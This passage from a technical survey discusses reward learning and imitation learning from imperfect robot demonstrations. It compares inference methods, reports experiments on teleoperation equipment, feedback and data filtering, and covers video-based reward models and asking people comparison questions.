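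They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts to a goal. Simulated demonstrators knew about some portals and ignored the rest. In one case, each new demonstrator knew about one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, and it was different for each. Every demonstrator gave 100 recordings of 40 steps. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

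| What the demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, the feasible-set method learned to value all of them, while maximum entropy IRL barely improved.

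The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic questions that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, this win rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that the researchers report for a constant reward.

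The comparison favours the feasible-set method in two ways. First, only that method had a baseline to compare with the demonstrators, and in the language task the baseline wrote "unknown" for every tool, the same mistake the demonstrators made. Second, maximum entropy IRL had β fixed at 1 and rewards that had to sum to one, so it couldn't rescale the reward to fit the data as it normally would. The experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from intersecting the constraints.

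### Where maximum entropy and ranking methods stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also constructed cases where their first recovery theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small gap, but maximum entropy and ranking methods still have a large error.

Their argument against maximum entropy IRL uses an example with one good demonstrator and many bad ones. Suppose one operator picks the right grip 90% of the time and two others always pick the wrong one, so 30% of all choices are right. With β = 1 for everyone, the maximum entropy method infers that the wrong grip is better by 0.85, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. If the declared limits are 0.1 for the good operator and 1 for the others, the feasible-set method allows the wrong grip to be better by at most 0.11. Lowering β for the bad operators weakens their influence, but enough of them can still outweigh the good one.

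The feasible-set method does better because the bad operators have a limit of 1, which excludes no reward, so their demonstrations don't affect the result. However, someone had to specify that these operators might be entirely wrong and that the good operator was not.

The example used to argue against ranking has four operators and three grips. One operator always uses the best grip, two nearly always use a mediocre one, and the fourth always uses a bad one. The ranking places each of the first three operators above the fourth but does not compare those three with one another. Two of the three comparisons favour the mediocre grip, so the T-REX loss gives it all the reward. The feasible-set method recovers the best grip because the operator who uses it has a declared limit of zero. If the ranking also placed that operator above the two mediocre ones, the T-REX loss would give all the reward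 to the best grip instead. The example therefore shows only that an incomplete ranking can produce the wrong reward.

### Who sets the limit, and what if it is too low?

The feasible-set method replaces a model of each demonstrator with a limit on that demonstrator's shortfall. This limit is hard to obtain because the shortfall is measured in units of the reward the learner is trying to discover. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and call for better ways to choose them. Both of their experiments used a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, and neither tested a limit that was too low.

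In the cup example, the true target is 4 cm, and the true losses are 1 for operator A and 4 for operator B.

| Limit for A | Limit for B | Targets A allows | Targets B allows | Targets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 to 4 cm | 4 to 8 cm | 4 cm |
| 2.25 | 6.25 | 1.5 to 4.5 cm | 3.5 to 8.5 cm | 3.5 to 4.5 cm |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.5 to 3.5 cm | 4 to 8 cm | None |
| 0.25 | 9 | 2.5 to 3.5 cm | 3 to 9 cm | 3 to 3.5 cm |

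Setting a limit too high leaves the learner uncertain but keeps the true target in range, while setting one too low rules the target out. In the third row, the researcher can at least see from the contradiction that something is wrong. In the last row, a high limit for operator B hides the mistake about operator A, and the learner becomes confident in a range that excludes the true target.

Contradictory constraints may be harder to detect in the neural-network version of the method, which replaces the constraints with penalties and so produces a compromise instead of no answer. A researcher would have to notice that the penalties remain high.

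When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually lowering them while watching the penalties and the performance on validation data. If a researcher does this with the same limit for both operators, the constraints remain compatible until the limit reaches 2.25, when only a target of 4.5 cm satisfies them. This is the midpoint between the operators, not the true target, because equal limits imply that both operators are equally bad. Validation could reveal the error only if the researcher has an independent measure of success.

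Execution noise makes it easy to set the limit too low. Suppose operator A's landings average 3 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The average loss for a target of m cm is then (3 − m)² + 1, which is 2 for the true target. Someone who considers only the 1 cm bias would set a limit of 1. The scatter alone contributes 1 to the loss, so the only target that meets this limit for operator A is 3 cm.

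Trials with a marked spot could supply a limit on the size of the error, but they would also show its direction, so a learner could subtract the error. The limit is more useful when the size of the error is stable but its direction changes with the layout of the task. It would still need a safety margin in case the operator does worse in the real task than in the trials.

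## Does it help more to collect cleaner demonstrations?

An operator who can feel the cup touch the table is less likely to press too hard, so the learner has one fewer error to correct. Better equipment can reduce errors like overshoot even if nobody has modeled them or knows how large they are, but it can't improve recordings that already exist.

In November 2026 the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team published *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*. The team has recorded more than 200,000 hours of robot demonstrations, but most of its findings on data quality come from small controlled experiments.

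### Better controls, softer contact and less delay

One experiment compared ways to control a robot with two arms, a waist and a moving base. Operators using only hand controllers had to switch between the robot's body parts. In the best alternative, software moved the waist and operators steered the head and base with a headset, so they could move everything at once. Over 30 attempts with each arrangement, the median time to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table fell from 35.7 to 16.7 seconds.

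Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HATS*, also removed the need to switch between arms, but they did it by having an AI agent control two arms of a four-arm robot while one person controlled the other two. Operators succeeded in 86.4% of attempts, compared with 50.7% when one person switched between all four arms. Much of this difference comes from three tasks that cannot be done at all by switching. On the other four tasks, success rates were similar, but the average time fell from 15.3 to 11.3 seconds with the agent.

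Maniformer also compares two motor controllers. A stiff controller keeps pushing towards the commanded position even if something is in the way, while a compliant one yields on contact. Compliance raised the success rate from 83% to 100% for opening a door and from 80% to 100% for wiping a whiteboard, but made no difference for stacking blocks. In representative recordings of the door task, it lowered the peak force from 120.5 to 34.6 newtons. A learner that inferred how hard the operator wanted to pull from the stiff controller's recordings would therefore start from a figure more than three times as high.

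Delay did the most harm when targets were small. In a simulation, adding 200 ms of delay doubled the average time to reach a 2 cm target, from about 13 to 26 seconds. Reducing the total delay below about 100 ms brought little benefit. Smoothing can itself cause delay. Some filters took less than 0.01 ms to compute but made the robot's motion lag by more than 200 ms at certain frequencies.

### Which errors do copied policies keep?

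The team then trained policies to copy demonstrations of a robot moving blocks. It replaced 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the 100 demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. The replacements had 33% longer wrist paths on average and about 1.8 times the jerk.

| Measure | Source | No detours | 80% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path | Demonstrations | 0.83 m | 1.04 m |
| Wrist path | Copied policy | 0.94 m | 1.13 m |
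| Joint jerk | Demonstrations | 3.29 rad/s³ | 5.46 rad/s³ |
| Joint jerk | Copied policy | 3.23 rad/s³ | 4.21 rad/s³ |

The policy kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk, and it took 29% longer to finish. Less of the jerk may have carried over because sudden accelerations happen at different moments in each recording, so a model that predicts typical actions smooths them out. A detour is a longer run of consistent actions, which is easier to copy.

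In another experiment, on calibration, the researchers added fixed errors to the recorded joint angles in demonstrations of a robot passing a test tube between its hands and inserting it into a rack. They ran 30 trials with each mixture of training data.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 clean demonstrations | 63.3% |
| 25 clean, 75 with errors mostly in one direction | 66.7% |
| None clean, errors mostly in one direction | 26.7% |
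| None clean, errors that average zero | 20.0% |

When a quarter of the demonstrations were clean, the policy performed as well as one trained only on clean demonstrations. The team suggests that the policy learned to rely more on the cameras than on the joint readings. Errors that averaged zero did not cancel out, because each demonstration still paired its actions with the wrong joint angles. When the robot running the policy was itself miscalibrated, all 30 trials failed.

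All these results concern policies trained to copy demonstrations. The team inferred no rewards, used a single policy model and added the calibration errors artificially. The results still suggest how the same faults could affect a learned reward.

Suppose the shortest possible wrist path is 0.75 m, and a Boltzmann learner assumes that the probability of an extra length ℓ is proportional to exp(−wℓ), where w is the penalty per metre. The average extra length is then 1/w. The clean demonstrations average 0.08 m extra, which gives w = 12.5. When 80% of the demonstrations contain detours, the average is 0.29 m, which gives w = 3.4. The learner would infer that people mind extra distance only about a quarter as much, even if an awkward controller caused every detour.

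Calibration errors could also be more harmful to a reward than to a copied policy. If the reward depends on a hand position calculated from joint angles, the learner cannot rely on the cameras instead. A 1 cm error in the recorded position then shifts the preferred spot for the cup by 1 cm. A correctly calibrated robot would miss by that distance, although a robot with the same calibration error would still put the cup in the right place.

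### Telling operators what went wrong

Operators often learn only whether an attempt succeeded. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, tested software that gives written advice after each attempt. A vision-language model estimates from the video how far the task has progressed. Other software measures jerk, stalling, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and commands close to the robot's limits. A language model turns these results into advice, such as holding an object by its end so the other hand has room to take it.

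In a check on 100 recorded attempts, the software detected 24 of the 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes. It took 43 seconds to analyse an attempt, but if it started during the attempt, it finished about 20 seconds after the attempt ended. An expert needed about 15 seconds.

Three novices then used a humanoid robot to pass an object from one hand to the other and drop it in a bin. Each made 30 attempts:

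| Operator | Success rate | Errors per attempt | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 87% | 1.4 | 51.0 s |
| No feedback on this task | 67% | 2.0 | 45.4 s |
| No feedback at all | 53% | 2.9 | 71.8 s |

Each row covers only one person, so differences in ability could explain the results. The software that gave the advice also counted the errors, and an attempt with three errors or fewer counted as a success. The operator may therefore have learned to meet the software's criteria. The study did not test whether a robot learned better from the resulting demonstrations.

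### Restoring the sense of touch

Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, tested what a robot learned. They put a touch sensor on a robot finger and reproduced the pattern of contact under the operator's fingertip with 32 small inflatable domes. They compared this with two coarser patterns and with no pattern. Operators could feel overall forces in every condition.

Twelve people felt for one of two buttons 1 cm apart, and ten rolled a peg forwards and back. They could not see what they were doing. Each person made 12 attempts per condition. The table compares the full touch pattern with no touch pattern. Deviation is how far each person's path differed from the path they made with their own finger on the device.

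| Task | Reduction in time | Reduction in deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a button | 46% | 77% |
| Rolling a peg | 33% | 28% |

The full pattern also made movements more consistent within each person and between people. For the buttons, though, a display with only two regions did about as well as one with all 32 domes, and some participants found it easier to interpret.

The researchers trained two policies to copy the peg demonstrations and ran each until it had succeeded 12 times. The policy trained on demonstrations with full touch needed 13 attempts (92.3% success), and the other needed 19 (63.2%). The first policy failed once and the second failed seven times, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The first policy was also 29% faster.

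Kota and colleagues argue that touch mainly removed mistakes such as overshoots and slips, and left operators free to use different valid strategies. With fewer accidental overshoots, reward learning is less likely to treat an error as a preference. But if equipment pushed everyone towards one strategy, less could be inferred from the data about how people compare the alternatives.

### What the operator sees

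A robot hand can block the operator's view of the object it is about to grasp. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) replaced the image of a simulated hand with 11 points at its joints and fingertips for two groups of novices. One group saw all 11 points highlighted, and the other saw only those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. A third group saw the hand's real shape. Each group had six novices, who each made 100 attempts to put a mug in a box.

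The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations at a time, so that differences in the number of successes would not affect the comparison. One kind of policy used the robot's joint readings and a three-dimensional image of the scene. The other used the positions of the hand points and two points on the mug.

| What the operator saw | Successful demonstrations | Success of image-based policy | Success of point-based policy |
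|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| All points highlighted | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger highlighted | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Real hand (four experts) | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

Highlighting the thumb and index finger helped novices succeed more often and made the jerk in their movements more consistent, but their demonstrations produced the weakest image-based policy. Their point-based policy was the best among the novice groups, but only by one percentage point. The groups were small and their success rates varied widely, so the ranking is uncertain. Even so, an operator can act consistently on cues that the learner does not have.

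The Maniformer team found a clearer example. A robot had to pick up a block with its nearer hand, but the block started outside the camera's view. When operators stood in the room and could see the block, the policy trained on their demonstrations chose the correct hand in 50% of trials, no better than chance. When operators made the robot lean over and look before choosing, the resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. A reward learner given only the original camera images would also lack the block's position. The choice of hand would look random, and the learner could infer that the operator doesn't care which hand is nearer.

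### Choosing which recordings to keep

Researchers can also discard poor recordings afterwards. They need a measure of quality to do this, and each of the common measures misses something.

| Measure | What it captures | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Variation between attempts, often the standard deviation of path length or jerk divided by its mean | An operator who overshoots every time looks consistent |
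| Action divergence | The gap between the demonstrators' actions and a learned policy's actions in the same states | Two equally good routes can look like disagreement |
| Jerk | Abrupt changes in acceleration | Sensor noise and useful corrections both raise it |
| Stalling | The share of time with almost no command | A careful pause to look counts as a fault |

Narayanan and colleagues use a version of jerk that does not depend on the length or duration of the movement:

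log[(T³/v²) ∫ |jerk|² dt],

where T is the duration and v is the maximum speed. The smooth 32 cm reach from the earlier example scores 5.3. If a tracker with 0.5 mm errors records the same reach at 50 Hz and the software differences the raw positions, the score rises to about 11. A filter based on this measure could therefore reject an operator because of a poor sensor.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) found that path length and jerk did not reliably indicate demonstration quality across tasks. Its own measure, based on the frequencies in the movement, worked better for removing bad demonstrations from two mixed data sets.

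Even an accurate filter has a cost. As *Learning from the Best* (2026) notes, keeping only the clean demonstrations can reduce the variance of the actions but leaves a smaller sample. Suppose a share α of N demonstrations is clean, with variance σ_c², and the rest are noisy, with variance σ_n². If both groups intended the same action, the variance of the overall average is

[ασ_c² + (1 − α)σ_n²]/N.

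If a fraction α of N demonstrations is clean, with variance σ_c², and the rest are noisy, with variance σ_n², then averaging only the clean ones gives an estimate with variance σ_c²/(αN). This is lower than the variance from averaging all N only if σ_n²/σ_c² is greater than (1 + α)/α. When half the demonstrations are clean, for example, filtering helps only if the noisy ones have more than three times the variance of the clean ones. Below that threshold, it is better to keep every demonstration, and better still to give the noisy ones less weight.

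### Replacing noisy actions

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* keeps every recording but lets the learner change the actions slightly. For each recorded action, the learner treats every action within a radius Δ as one the person might have intended. It then looks for a policy that chooses confidently within each of these sets.

Let π be the policy, and let π̂ be the same policy restricted to one set and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. If Z is the total probability that π gives to the set, the loss for that recorded action is

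H(π̂) − log Z.

The entropy H(π̂) is low when the policy clearly favours one action in the set. The second term is low when the policy rarely chooses an action outside the set. Neither term requires the policy to choose the action the person demonstrated.

Suppose an operator moves the cup at 4.8, 5.3 and 5.1 cm/s in three neighbouring states. With Δ = 0.4, any constant speed from 4.9 to 5.2 cm/s lies in all three sets. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states, so the policy will probably choose nearly the same speed in all three. When Δ = 0, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning, and when Δ is very large, any deterministic policy fits, however little it resembles the demonstrations.

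The researchers tested Counterfactual Behavior Cloning against other methods on three simulated tasks, adding uniform noise between −σ and σ to optimal actions, which had a maximum size of 1. Without noise, all the methods performed about equally. As σ approached 1, every method got worse, but Counterfactual Behavior Cloning generally declined less than the others. In an image-based car-racing task, all the methods fell to chance level at the highest noise.

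Twenty people also used a joystick to teach a real robot to play air hockey, each recording two minutes of play. Across 50 rounds of training, robots that used the new method hit the puck more often than robots trained with any of three alternatives (p < 0.001). On an existing set of 300 human demonstrations of a robot moving a can, the new method's success rate was 21% higher in relative terms than ordinary cloning's.

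The method has trouble when there are several good ways to do a task. If some people pass to the left of a laptop and others to the right, the method will probably learn only one side. Too large a radius can make it perform worse than ordinary cloning. It also cannot detect a constant error, since an operator who always moves 1 cm/s too fast already gives simple, consistent demonstrations.

The method outputs a policy, not a reward. A researcher could run IRL on the changed actions, but a Boltzmann learner would then treat the artificial consistency as evidence that the demonstrator cared more about accuracy. If the changes cut the scatter from 1 cm to 0.3 cm, the learner would give accuracy 11 times as much weight.

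### What filtering can hide from a reward learner

A bad demonstration may be harmful to copy but still informative about the reward. For example, heavy smoothing or a filter based on jerk could remove the quick correction that shows an operator fears a fall.

Filtering by outcome can distort the learned reward even more. In the earlier example, the operator loses one point for each centimetre from the edge. An operator who aims 3 cm from the edge with a scatter of 1 cm behaves as if the penalty for a fall were about 230 points. If a researcher discards the 16% of attempts that land less than 2 cm from the edge, the remaining attempts average 3.3 cm with a scatter of 0.8 cm. These look like the work of a steadier person who keeps a larger margin, so a learner that doesn't account for the filter infers a penalty of about 10,600 points.

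Movements made to gather information can also look inefficient. The Maniformer team advises keeping both these movements and detours around obstacles, but removing corrections that the equipment caused. Path length alone can't separate these cases, so someone has to record why the operator took the longer path.

A shortage of recorded failures may weaken reward models trained on video, which score a robot's behaviour from images and a written instruction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of these models on robot recordings that people had ranked. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one example, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl despite an instruction not to, and all three models still gave it high rewards. Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of recorded failures,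 which are expensive to collect and which researchers often filter out. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also finds that such models learn mostly from successes and artificial failures.

In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) adapted a reward model with failures from one of four sources: a person guiding the robot's arm, a robot acting on its own, videos of human hands, or a simulation. They then used each adapted model to train a robot on three real tasks, with 20 test trials per task. Average success was 40% with the original reward model and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted ones.

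In the cup-stacking task, the original reward model gave about half the maximum score before any cup had moved, and training with it cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. The adapted models were also trained on successful attempts at the same tasks, so the failures may not explain all of the improvement. People or the simulator had labelled how much of the task the robot completed in each failed attempt. Without labels or a ranking, a learner could treat the failures as examples of what the person wanted.

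### When to ask a question instead

Another demonstration helps little if the person will neglect the same feature again, so Merker and colleagues use comparisons for poorly demonstrated features.

The robot first uses the demonstrations to estimate a normal distribution over the reward weights. It keeps this distribution for well-demonstrated features, moves the weights of irrelevant features close to zero, and discards all information about neglected features. It then chooses the pair of movements whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty.

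Removing information can help by preventing false confidence, which would stop the robot from asking. Suppose the robot is learning whether an operator likes or dislikes being close to a laptop, and people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If both possibilities seem equally likely, one answer provides about 0.71 bits of information. But if careless demonstrations have made the robot 99% sure of one of them, the expected gain is only 0.04 bits, so the robot will ask about something else even if its belief is wrong.

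In simulation, this method recovered a reward that performed 13.0% better than the standard approach's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. If the robot mistook a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one, it lost useful evidence and started from a worse estimate.

Twelve people answered ten questions per task about a robot carrying coffee. Correcting the initial belief and telling people which feature to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the researchers told the robot which feature was missing, so the study did not test whether it could identify the feature from real demonstrations.

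Focusing on one feature also has drawbacks. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how they would trade it against the others. Some participants said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

Answering questions took much less physical effort than giving demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, compared with 31.7 in an earlier study where people guided the robot by hand. Total workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, but this difference was not statistically significant.

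Comparisons are especially useful against habitual motor errors. An operator who always places the cup 3 cm from the edge can look at cups placed at 3 cm and 4 cm and choose 4 cm. Comparisons are less suitable when the person cannot judge the difference by eye, as with how hard a gripper should press. In such cases, a demonstration with touch feedback may be better evidence.
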